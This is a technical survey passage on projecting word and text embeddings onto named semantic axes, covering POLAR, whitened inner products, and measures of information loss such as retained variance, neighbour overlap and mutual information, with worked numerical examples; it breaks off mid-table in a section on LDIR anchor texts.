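Two vectors sometimes overlap because both contain a third, named property. Let "good" be (1, 0, 0), "kind" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "soft" (0.6, 0, 0.8). "Kind" and "soft" have a cosine of 0.36, but their residuals after projection onto "good" are (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8), which are perpendicular. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) study this relation in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given a set of others if their residuals are perpendicular after projection onto the span of that set. The relation is meant to express a kind of independence, as when "eggplant" and "tomato"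 have nothing more in common once one accounts for "vegetable".

Jiang and co-authors tested the idea on word embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Using nine categories of ten words each, they removed the direction of a category's name from the embeddings. This reduced the similarity between words in that category more than in other categories. The one exception was "food", whose removal also made the beverages much less similar to one another.

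Jiang and colleagues also looked for small sets of words that account for everything a given word shares with the rest of the vocabulary. The vocabulary has 49,815 words, far more than the space has dimensions, so a word's vector is usually a combination of other words' vectors, and a set that leaves nothing shared must reproduce the whole vector. Because this is too strict, they require only that the other words' residuals have an average cosine of zero with the given word's residual. This average was 0.345 with one candidate word and 0.008 when choosing from ten. Positive and negative cosines can cancel, however, so an average near zero does not mean that nothing is left to explain.

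### POLAR

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, applied the pseudo-inverse to a much larger set of axes. They collected 1,468 pairs of antonyms and computed the difference dᵢ between the embeddings in each pair. With these differences as the rows of a matrix D, a word with embedding x gets the new embedding

x′ = (Dᵀ)⁺x.

Each entry of x′ is a coordinate for a named pair, such as "hot" and "cold". The word vectors have length one, but the differences between paired vectors are not rescaled.

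Mathew and colleagues propose three ways to select a smaller set of pairs. The first chooses pairs at random and averages the results over several draws. The second keeps the pairs on which the vocabulary's scores vary most, but it ignores overlap, so it may keep several pairs that measure almost the same thing. The third starts with the highest-variance pair and repeatedly adds the pair whose average inner product with those already chosen is lowest. This is meant to produce a nearly perpendicular set, but the formula uses the signed inner product instead of its absolute value. After choosing (1, 0), the method would choose (−0.9, 0.44) over (0, 1), even though (−0.9, 0.44) is almost the first axis reversed.

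The main tests used all the pairs, with 300-dimensional Word2Vec and GloVe embeddings. Mathew and colleagues tested word similarity by comparing the cosines between words with human ratings of the same word pairs. The table shows the rank correlations before and after the change.

| Dataset | Word2Vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.442 → 0.433 | 0.374 → 0.455 |
| WS353-S (similarity) | 0.772 → 0.758 | 0.695 → 0.777 |
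| WS353-R (relatedness) | 0.635 → 0.554 | 0.600 → 0.683 |
| WS353 (both) | 0.700 → 0.643 | 0.646 → 0.733 |
| MC | 0.800 → 0.789 | 0.786 → 0.869 |
| RG | 0.760 → 0.764 | 0.817 → 0.808 |
| MEN | 0.771 → 0.761 | 0.736 → 0.783 |
| RW (rare words) | 0.534 → 0.484 | 0.384 → 0.451 |
| MT-771 | 0.671 → 0.659 | 0.684 → 0.678 |

It is tempting to read the Word2Vec column as the price of interpretability, but these runs discard nothing. If the 1,468 differences span all 300 dimensions, as they almost certainly do, one can recover the original embedding exactly as x = Dᵀx′. What changes is the geometry. The inner product of two new embeddings is

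x′·y′ = xᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹y,

which gives less weight to directions in which antonyms differ a lot. Suppose a plane has only the differences (2, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6, but their coordinates are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The correlations in the table therefore show whether this reweighting suits an embedding. It suited GloVe on seven of the nine datasets and Word2Vec on only one.

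The classification results should be read with the same caution. With Word2Vec, accuracy fell from 0.947 to 0.922 for separating baseball from hockey articles, rose from 0.812 to 0.849 for separating articles on atheism and Christianity, and barely changed for classifying questions by type (0.954 to 0.958). Any linear classifier on the original embeddings has an exact equivalent on the new ones, so these differences must come from something else, such as the penalties used in training, the nonlinear classifiers that Mathew and colleagues also tried, or chance.

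Projection can lose information only in runs with fewer than 300 axes, the number needed to span the space. Mathew and colleagues plot these runs and describe them in general terms. Accuracy rose with the number of axes, and about 200 were enough for results comparable to the original embeddings on several tasks. The tasks that needed the fewest axes were sports and religion news, question types, sentiment and the bracketing of noun phrases (whether "blood pressure medicine" groups as "blood pressure" plus "medicine"). Analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France" needed about 600 axes. Since 300 axes already span the space, the lower accuracy between 300 and 600 reflects altered distances, not lost information. The two deliberate selection methods did better than random choice when there were few axes, but there was little difference when there were many.

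These runs are weak evidence that antonyms capture what matters. A random 200-dimensional subspace of a 300-dimensional space keeps on average two thirds of a vector's squared length, which may be enough to choose between two topics for an article using the average of its word vectors. The random selection drew from the antonym pairs, so it does not show how well 200 random directions would do.

Mathew and colleagues left the region around 300 axes out of their plots because the coordinates there were unreliable. For independent random axes in 300 dimensions, the condition number is about 10 with 200 axes, 120 with 290 and 14 with 400, and it falls below 3 with 1,468. (With more than 300 axes, this ignores combinations of axes that cancel exactly.) The same thing happens with antonym differences, although they are not random. When the number of axes is close to the number of dimensions, some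 combination of the axes nearly cancels, and the pseudo-inverse magnifies any component in the corresponding direction. Adding many more axes reduces this magnification by covering those directions better.

To check whether the named entries make sense, Mathew and colleagues took 100 random words. For each word, they listed the five pairs with the largest coordinates and five random pairs from the bottom half, and three people chose the five that best described the word. The pair chosen most often was in POLAR's top five for 87.6% of the words, compared with 50% by chance. The two chosen most often were both in the top five for 66.7%, compared with 22% by chance, but all five matched for only 8.6%. The three people also disagreed with one another beyond the first two or three pairs.

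The coordinates make sense even though the 1,468 axes are highly redundant, because with this many axes the coordinate for pair i equals dᵢᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹x, which is a score on that pair's difference computed with the new inner product. Some of the successes are trivial, however, because the top pair contains the word itself. The top pair was "apple" and "orange" for "apple", "cool" and "geek" for "cool", and "run" and "stop" for "run".

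### How many dimensions named axes share

If named axes overlap enough, a few dimensions may be enough to represent them. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this on the input embeddings of language models, which assign one vector to each token (a word or part of a word). Their human data came from a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, in which 1,750 people rated 360 words, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped the words that the models split into several tokens, which left 301. They also removed 12 of the 40 scales because these duplicated others, had ratings that varied too much, or had too few usable antonyms.

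Each of the 28 remaining axes was the average of the vector differences between ten pairs of antonyms, with each difference first scaled to length one. A word's score was the cosine between its vector and the axis. In three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

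The relations between the axes also resembled those between the human scales. For each pair of scales, Kozlowski and his co-authors compared the correlation in the survey with the correlation between the model's scores. In Gemma 3 12B, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82 over the 301 words and at 0.73 when the model's scores covered the whole vocabulary. The cosines between the axes, which do not depend on which words are scored, correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations.

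The first three principal components of the 28 scores account for between 40% and 55% of their variance, compared with the 10.7% expected if the scores were uncorrelated and varied equally. In the survey, the three components corresponded to the factors that Osgood's group had found: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity. In the Gemma models, the first component was again evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second was closer to vibrancy, ranging from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery".

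The 40% to 55% is a share of the variance of the 28 scores, not of the embeddings. Replacing the 28 scores with three numbers would therefore keep about half of the scores' variance. The scores already omit everything in the embeddings that lies outside the span of the axes, which has at most 28 dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 28 random directions would capture on average 2.8% of the embeddings' variance. Named axes may capture more, but Kozlowski and his co-authors did not measure this.

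*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), a follow-up, analyses the variance of the scores and the variance of the axes separately. It uses activations from the middle layers of two Llama models, with 360 words and 32 axes. The correlations with human ratings were higher, ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Three components explained more than 70% of the variance of the scores, but only a little over 45% of the variance of the axis vectors in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. As with Ying and colleagues' probes, the scores on two axes can be more strongly correlated than the axes are aligned, because the correlation also depends on how the words vary.

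Overlap also matters when editing embeddings, because moving x by a distance t along a changes its score on b by t(a·b). In the example, moving u by 1 along the size axis raises its danger score by 0.6. This change follows from geometry alone, and the model's behaviour need not change with it. To test whether it does, Kozlowski and colleagues asked models which of two opposites they associated with a word, such as whether "winter" is more kind or more cruel. They then shifted the word's vector by 35% of its length along a different axis, such as ugly to beautiful, restored its original length and asked again.

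The side effects on the answers were proportional to the cosine between the two axes. For the most closely aligned axes in the smallest model, they averaged about ten percentage points. Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern in the middle layers. The side effects were much weaker in their larger model, but so were the intended effects, which suggests that the larger model is harder to edit in general.

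Changing the danger score without changing the size score requires moving u along (0, 1.25, 0), the vector that gives the danger coordinate. This vector is perpendicular to the size axis, but it does not point from "safe" to "dangerous".

### The choice of inner product

All of these cosines assume the ordinary inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training gives no reason to prefer it. The last layer of a language model represents a text x by a vector λ(x) and each possible next word y by a vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the angles between the word vectors. For example, if A doubles the first entry, the perpendicular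 vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product by requiring causally separable concepts to be perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change in both ways at once.

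They assume that among words drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they pick

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀC⁻¹w,

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors γ. They concede that they have no principle for choosing this member of the family over the others. Using it is equivalent to whitening, which here means multiplying every word vector by C^(−1/2) and then taking ordinary inner products.

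In the plane of a and b, let each word's vector be sa + tb, with s and t independent and of variance 1, as in the example with principal components. Then C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and aᵀC⁻¹b = 0, so whitening makes the two axes perpendicular. The word (3, 1) has an ordinary size score of 3, but its score with the new inner product is 2.25, the same as its coordinate. Whitening therefore corrects for overlap among all the directions in which the vocabulary varies, while the coordinates correct for overlap only among a chosen set of axes.

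The choice of inner product also affects projection. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an invertible linear change preserves the dimension of a subspace but not angles. Axes span the same subspace under every inner product, but the point in it nearest to a given vector can differ. In the example, the nearest point to (3, 1) on the size axis is (3, 0) with the ordinary inner product and (2.25, 0) with the whitened one. Retained variance is also no longer useful after whitening, because the data then vary equally in every direction. Any k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space therefore retains exactly k/d of the variance, whatever its axes mean.

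Park, Choe and Veitch estimated directions in LLaMA-2 for 27 concepts, mostly grammatical changes, translations and relations such as country to capital. Under their inner product, most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as the ten verb forms, overlapped. The ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts perpendicular in this model, though clearly less well than theirs. In Gemma 2B, only their inner product reflected the concepts' meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch also used the whitened directions to edit the representations of texts such as "Long live the". Moving along the gender direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king".

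Kozlowski and colleagues applied the same whitening to their embeddings, and the average correlation between scores and human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that the overlap between axes is part of the meaning. People's judgements of kindness draw on whatever kindness shares with softness and goodness, and whitening removes that overlap.

Park, Choe and Veitch want to measure or change one concept without disturbing others that could vary independently, so the shared part is unwanted. Kozlowski and his co-authors want scores that match how people describe things, and the shared part is useful for that. The two results are compatible, because matching people's ratings and isolating a concept are separate properties, and neither guarantees the other. For a subspace meant to describe items to people, agreement with ratings is the more relevant test.

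The 20% drop may also come from amplified noise. Whitening magnifies directions in which the vocabulary hardly varies, and an axis built from ten word pairs probably contains a lot of noise in those directions. Kozlowski and his co-authors did not separate this effect from the removal of shared meaning. A milder correction, such as (C + λI)⁻¹ in place of C⁻¹, would help distinguish the two effects.

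A small whitened inner product between two axes is poor evidence that their concepts are separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality Park's group reported appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite a finding that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, and add that the theory covers only a model's last layer. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless uses a small whitened inner product as a sign of separability across languages. The results of the edits and the remaining overlap between related concepts are better evidence for the method.

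Some researchers build whitening into training so they do not have to correct the axes afterward. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) did this for seven types of object in photographs. The average similarity between images of different types was 0.35 times the similarity within a type, compared with 0.94 times in standard networks. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives another reason to want perpendicular directions, arguing that models need them to handle new combinations of familiar concepts.

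In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) note that their earlier edits controlled only the ratio between two words' probabilities. An edit can leave the ratio of "King" to "king" unchanged while shifting probability from both to an unrelated word. Their new method replaces the fixed matrix C, which defined the inner product, with the covariance of the word vectors weighted by the words' current probabilities, and recomputes it after each small step. In Gemma 3 4B and an image-text model, this preserved the probabilities of unrelated outputs better than adding a fixed vector did. The appropriate inner product then differs between texts, so no single projection matrix would suit them all.

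## Measuring information loss and distortion

The choice of axes determines the projection matrix P and therefore what the projection discards. No single number describes this loss. A projection can keep nearly all of the embeddings' variance and still change every item's nearest neighbour, or discard most of the variance without affecting a classifier. The measures below therefore capture different kinds of loss, and most are hard to interpret without a reference point.

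### Retained variance

Let Σ now be the covariance matrix of all the centred embeddings. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of its diagonal entries and equals the total variance. The retained variance is the share that lies inside the subspace,

tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ).

The mean squared residual is the variance lost by the projection in absolute units, tr(Σ) − tr(PΣ). The share of variance is better for comparing embeddings of different scales, but otherwise the two measures are interchangeable.

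Suppose Σ is diag(6, 3, 1) and the only axis is a = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For a single axis, tr(PΣ) is aᵀΣa, which is 0.36 × 6 + 0.64 × 3 = 4.08. The total variance is 10, so the axis retains 40.8% of it and the mean squared residual is 5.92.

Whether 40.8% is a lot depends on what other axes retain. No k-dimensional subspace retains more than the first k principal components, and here the first component, (1, 0, 0), retains 60%. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space retains k/d on average, because the average of P over all orientations is (k/d)I. That is 33.3% for one axis in three dimensions. Random axes retain from 10% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so a random axis could easily retain as much as the axis a does.

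The alignment index is the retained variance divided by the most that any subspace of the same dimension could retain. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used it in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* to test whether a monkey's brain activity occupies the same subspace when the monkey prepares a reach as when it makes one. For the axis a, the index is 40.8/60 = 0.68.

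Their random baseline is stricter than k/d because they drew random subspaces using the covariance of the data, which made high-variance directions more likely. In the example, a random axis drawn this way retains about 42% on average, slightly more than the axis *a* does. This baseline is fairer for an axis built from seed words, because the difference between two randomly chosen words also tends to point in high-variance directions.

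The alignment index becomes uninformative when k is close to d. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* notes that the index is always 1 when k equals d. In the example, the worst plane retains 40% of the variance and the best retains 90%, so every plane has an index of at least 0.44.

### Why variance is not information

Suppose the embeddings in the example are normally distributed and a label is "yes" when the third coordinate is positive and "no" otherwise. Projecting onto the best plane, which contains the first two coordinates, retains 90% of the variance but loses all information about the label because it removes the third coordinate.

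Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, found milder cases in real embeddings. They split the 300 principal components of three word embeddings into the top, middle and bottom hundred, and classified sentences using each group separately. In GloVe, the top hundred accounted for 52.9% of the variance and the middle hundred for 37.1%, yet the middle hundred classified film reviews more accurately (73.0% against 70.7%). In word2vec, the top hundred accounted for 62.8% of the variance and the bottom hundred for only 15.1%, but the bottom hundred classified questions by type more accurately (72.2% against 70.0%).

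The top hundred components did better than the middle hundred in 21 of the 27 comparisons, so variance was still a useful guide to accuracy on these tasks. Variance was a poor guide to grammar, though. When Raunak and colleagues predicted the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, the bottom hundred components did best in both word2vec and fastText.

### Distances, neighbours and cosines

The squared distance between two random embeddings averages 2 tr(Σ) before projection and 2 tr(PΣ) after it. The fraction of variance retained is therefore also the fraction of the average squared distance that projection preserves. Pairs that are far apart dominate this average, so large changes in the distances between close neighbours may barely affect it.

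For example, suppose one group of three items lies at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2.5, 1), and a second group has the same arrangement 20 units to the right. Projecting all six items onto the horizontal axis gives the following results.

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retained variance | tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ) | 96% |
| Distance ratio | ‖Px − Py‖ / ‖x − y‖ for each pair | 0.20 to 1 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the ranks of all the distances before and after | 0.88 |
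| Neighbour overlap | Share of each item's k nearest neighbours that stay the same (here k = 1) | 0% |

Projection changes every item's nearest neighbour. The retained variance and the rank correlation are high because they mostly reflect the gap between the groups, which hardly changes. A classifier that separates the two groups would work equally well after projection.

The distance ratios show how unevenly distances shrink. If every distance shrank by the same factor, the order of neighbours would not change, so the spread of the ratios matters more than their average. The smallest ratio identifies the pair whose distance shrinks by the largest factor, but that one pair may be unimportant.

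Rank correlation is not affected by any change that preserves the order of the distances or similarities, including uniform shrinking. It gives no extra weight to the closest pairs, which is a weakness in settings such as Park, Kim and Ko's retrieval tests.

Neighbour overlap focuses on the closest items, but it counts replacing one neighbour with an almost equally close one the same as losing a near-synonym. It also ignores changes of order within the top k. The overlap expected by chance is low, at k/(n − 1) for n items. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, measured the overlap of the top ten neighbours after reducing three 200-dimensional word embeddings to 32 principal components. The average overlaps were 26%, 28% and 48%, with a standard deviation across words of about 20 percentage points, so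 the average is a poor guide to any particular word's overlap.

The share of an item's squared length that the projection retains, ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖² for a centred embedding x, partly predicts how many of its neighbours it keeps. Loganathan and colleagues found that items with a larger share kept more of their neighbours in all eight settings they tested. But the relation was weak in some settings, with partial correlations ranging from 0.08 to 0.57 after controlling for other properties of the neighbourhood.

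The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. In the sentence-embedding model MiniLM, Loganathan and colleagues found that items in dense neighbourhoods kept more of their neighbours (a partial correlation of 0.42). The correlation fell to 0.19 when they measured how far neighbours moved in the ranking, and disappeared when they measured how well distances were preserved.

The change in cosine, cos(Px, Py) − cos(x, y), is positive if two items look more alike after projection and negative if they look less alike. This matters if a system compares cosines with a fixed threshold. Some of the change comes from the lower dimension alone, because cosines between random vectors in k dimensions have a typical size of 1/√k, which is 0.06 in 300 dimensions and 0.32 in ten. With a single axis, every cosine is 1 or −1, so the measure is useless. Comparing the change with that for random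 subspaces of the same dimension helps to separate the effect of the axes from the effect of the dimension.

### Loss on a task

Task loss is the score with the original embeddings minus the score with the projected ones. It is the most direct measure if the task is known, but it does not measure the loss on other tasks. It can also be far smaller than the loss of neighbours. Loganathan and colleagues reduced MiniLM's 384-dimensional embeddings to 128 principal components and searched a collection of scientific abstracts. About 22% of the top ten results changed, but nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 of how highly the relevant documents rank, fell by only 0.034. Most of the documents that changed places were presumably irrelevant to the query.

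For a classifier, the loss depends on whether one retrains it after the projection. A linear classifier with weights w gives the projected embedding the score w·Px, which equals (Pw)·x, so reusing the old weights discards the part of w outside the subspace. Retraining can find better weights within the subspace, so the retrained classifier's loss is a better measure of what a classifier can still learn from the projected embeddings.

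Some tasks can hardly reveal a loss of information, because random embeddings score about as well on them as trained ones. In the experiments of Raunak and colleagues, GloVe scored 78.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and random embeddings scored 77.1%. On classifying questions by type, GloVe scored 68.0% and random embeddings 70.0%. A small drop in task performance after projection suggests that little information was lost only if the original embeddings do much better than random ones.

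Tasks also differ greatly in their sensitivity to compression. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that removing most dimensions hurt classification much less than retrieval and sentence similarity. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) also found that compression generally reduced performance most on retrieval. But in *Beyond Multilingual Averages* (2026), which tested Portuguese embeddings, sentence similarity was among the more stable tasks. Because the order of sensitivity varies across studies, a subspace meant for general use needs testing on several kinds of task.

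### Information in bits

Mutual information is a measure that does not depend on a particular classifier or distance. It is defined using entropy. The entropy H(T) of a label T is the uncertainty about it in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of its values. A yes/no label with equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T|X) is how much knowing the embedding X reduces this uncertainty on average.

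A continuous, noise-free embedding contains infinitely many bits, since each entry has infinitely many digits, and reducing its dimension loses infinitely many of them. The number of bits lost is therefore not a useful measure, so Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Relative Information Loss in the PCA*, compute the share lost. They round every entry to a grid, measure the share of the rounded vector's entropy that the projection loses, and make the grid ever finer. If the data fill all d dimensions, the share approaches (d − k)/d for every k-dimensional subspace. Principal components do no better than random directions, because this measure gives every digit of an entry equal weight.

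For a finite vocabulary, the answer is different but no more useful. Identifying one of 50,000 equally likely words takes 15.6 bits, and projecting onto a single axis almost always preserves all of them, because each word gets a slightly different score. Anyone who knew every word's score could use an exact score to look up the full embedding.

A meaningful measure of information loss requires a noise level or a target. Suppose the embeddings are normally distributed and every direction has independent noise with variance σ². The noisy vector then contains ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/σ²) bits about the noise-free one, where λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. A noisy score on the axis a contains ½ log₂(1 + aᵀΣa/σ²) bits. For Σ = diag(6, 3, 1), these formulas give the following results.

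| Noise variance σ² | Total bits | Share kept by a | Share kept by the best axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 40.9% | 59.6% |
| 1 | 2.90 | 40.4% | 48.3% |
| 0.01 | 12.06 | 36.0% | 38.3% |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When the noise is large, the share of bits retained is close to the share of variance retained. As the noise goes to zero, the share of bits approaches k/d for every k-dimensional subspace, which agrees with Geiger and Kubin's result. The advantage of the best axis therefore shrinks as embeddings can be distinguished more finely.

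If there is a target T, such as whether an animal is dangerous, the loss is

I(T; X) − I(T; PX) = I(T; X | PX).

The right-hand side is the information that X still provides about T once PX is known. The equation holds because the information about T in the pair (X, PX) is the sum of I(T; PX) and I(T; X | PX), and the pair contains the same information about T as X alone, since PX is a function of X. The loss is never negative, because extra knowledge cannot increase the average uncertainty about T. In the example where the sign of the third coordinate determines the label, projecting onto the best plane loses the whole bit.

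*Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss* (Geiger and Kubin, 2012) shows that losses add up over successive steps, so the loss from projecting onto a plane and then onto a line within it is the sum of the losses from each step. The paper also reviews earlier results showing that principal components are the best choice if the target is a normally distributed signal and the embedding is that signal plus normal noise of equal variance in every direction. There is no reason to expect these conditions to hold for a target such as danger.

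### What a limited predictor can extract

A person reading a list of scores cannot use the fifth decimal place to look up a word, and neither can a linear classifier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(T|X) be the lowest average of −log₂ f(T|X) that any predictor f in V can achieve, where f(T|X) is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Let H_V(T) be the same quantity for predictors that ignore X. The V-information is then

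I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normal errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to the share of the target's variance that linear regression explains.

One can also measure how much of an embedding survives by predicting the whole embedding from its scores with linear regression and computing the share of variance explained. For the axis a, this share is aᵀΣ²a / (aᵀΣa × tr(Σ)), or 45.9%, which is more than the retained variance of 40.8%. The best prediction from a score s is (0.88s, 0.59s, 0), whereas the projected vector is (0.6s, 0.8s, 0). The regression explains more variance because the score is correlated with the residual and can therefore be used to predict part of what the projection discarded. The two measures agree if the subspace is the span of some of the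 principal components.

Processing an embedding cannot increase its mutual information with a target, but it can increase V-information. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a transformation "can only make existing information more usable". Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text, although a reader who cannot decrypt it can extract almost nothing.

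Projection can make a limited classifier more accurate. In the earlier example of two classes with a mean difference of (2, 1), a classifier that assigns each item to the nearer class mean is correct 73% of the time. Projecting the items onto the best classifier's direction beforehand raises this to 76%, because it removes variation that caused some of the errors. An unrestricted classifier would be correct 76% of the time with or without the projection.

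A linear classifier can only score higher after projection because of limited data or restrictions on the weights. Any linear classifier on projected embeddings is also a linear classifier on the original ones, with weights Pw, so with unlimited data the best one in the full space is at least as good. With few labels, fitting fewer weights can reduce overfitting. A higher score after projection is therefore not evidence that the discarded part contained no information about the label.

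### Guarantees for random projections

Orthogonal projection never increases the distance between two points, because by Pythagoras ‖Px − Py‖² equals ‖x − y‖² minus the squared distance between their residuals. It can reduce the distance to zero, as it did for u and v in the first example.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that a linear map to m dimensions can preserve all squared distances among n points to within a factor of 1 ± ε, where m grows in proportion to log(n)/ε² and does not depend on the original dimension d. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021) explains that the original proof projects the points onto a random m-dimensional subspace and multiplies the result by √(d/m). The scaling is needed because a random projection keeps only m/d of the squared length on average. The proof shows that a random subspace preserves all the distances to within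 the required factor with probability greater than one half.

The dimensions required are large. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) gives a formula with explicit constants. If a random map may fail for any given pair with probability at most δ, it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

Setting δ to 1/n² covers all the pairs. For 10,000 words, m is then about 8,200 for ε = 0.1 and about 460 for ε = 0.5. Even with ε = 1, which would allow distances to shrink to zero, the formula gives about 230, far more than a few dozen named axes.

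The guarantee also depends on choosing the subspace at random, independently of the data. Named axes are not chosen this way, so the guarantee does not cover them. If two items coincide after projection onto those axes, no rescaling can separate them. A chosen subspace may still preserve the distances in a particular dataset better than a random one, but only measurement can show this. Principal components have no such guarantee for individual pairs either, because they minimise the average squared residual.

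Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proves that fitting a linear map to the points can reduce the necessary dimension to the smallest of d, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε², up to a constant factor. Earlier work showed that some sets of points need this many dimensions under any map, even a nonlinear one. Real embeddings may need fewer. But Jain's map is fitted to preserve distances, so its directions need not be interpretable.

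### The error of an oblique projection

A projection matrix Π that is not symmetric is called oblique, and it usually does not map a vector to the nearest point in the subspace. Oblique projections arise when one finds the nearest point with a whitened inner product and then measures the error with the ordinary one. In the earlier whitening example, the projection sent (3, 1) to (2.25, 0) instead of the nearest point, (3, 0).

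Lebesgue's lemma limits the extra error. Let ‖Π‖ be the largest factor by which Π lengthens any vector. For every vector x and every subspace S onto which Π projects,

‖x − Πx‖ ≤ (1 + ‖Π‖) × (the distance from x to the nearest point of S).

To prove it, let s be any point of S. Since Πs = s, the error x − Πx equals (x − s) − Π(x − s), whose length is at most (1 + ‖Π‖)‖x − s‖. Choosing s as the point of S nearest to x gives the lemma.

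The lemma holds for any norm. If the norm comes from an inner product, the factor ‖Π‖ is enough. This follows from an identity in *Goal-oriented adaptive mesh refinement for non-symmetric functional settings* (2017), ‖Π − P‖² + 1 = ‖Π‖², where P is the orthogonal projection onto the same subspace. In the example, Π has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 0), so ‖Π‖ = 1.25. The smallest possible error for (3, 1) is 1, and the oblique projection's error is 1.25, the largest the bound allows.

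For two axes with cosine c, projecting onto one along the other gives ‖Π‖ = 1/√(1 − c²). This is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 but about 7 for a cosine of 0.99, so nearly parallel axes can make the error much larger. The bound compares the oblique projection's error only with the smallest error possible in the same subspace, which may already be large if the subspace is a poor choice.

### Reporting the loss

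A short protocol makes results for different subspaces comparable.

1. Centre the embeddings, and state which items were used to compute the mean and the covariance.
2. Report the dimension of the subspace, not just the number of axes.
3. Give the retained variance next to that of the principal components and of many random subspaces, all of the same dimension. Fit the principal components on separate data so that they do not benefit from chance patterns in the test items.
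4. Report neighbour overlap and rank correlation for the same three kinds of subspace, and show how much the overlap varies between items.
5. Measure the loss on several tasks, including at least one classification task and one retrieval task. Retrain any classifiers after projection, and include the score of random embeddings.

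## Measured losses in text and image embeddings

Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, use a close counterpart of projection onto named axes for whole texts. They choose a few hundred anchor texts and replace the embedding of every other text with its cosine similarities to the anchors' embeddings. For example, a paper title about named entity recognition (finding names in text) has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with an anchor on the same subject and 0.36 with an anchor about antennas. They tested several encoders (models that produce embeddings) with and without this step, so their results give direct estimates of the loss it causes.

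### What the anchors preserve

Let x be a text's embedding, scaled to length one, and let the rows of A be the anchors' embeddings, also of length one. The text's scores are s = Ax. Any part of x perpendicular to all the anchors adds nothing to the scores, so Ax = APx, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the anchors' span. The scores also determine the projected vector, since Px = A⁺s, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. The scores therefore lose exactly the information that the projection loses. The encoder AnglE produces 1,024-dimensional embeddings, so 500 anchors miss at least 524 dimensions.

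The cosine between two lists of scores, however, usually differs from the cosine between the projected vectors. The inner product of two lists is s·s′ = xᵀAᵀAx′, which gives more weight to directions in which the anchors have large components. POLAR's coordinates instead gave less weight to directions in which antonyms differ a lot. If the anchors in a plane are (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10, for example, the inner product gives the first axis nine times as much weight as the second.

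| | Vector | Scores × √10 | Cosine with query, vectors | Cosine with query, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| First document | (1, 3) | (6, 0) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Second document | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

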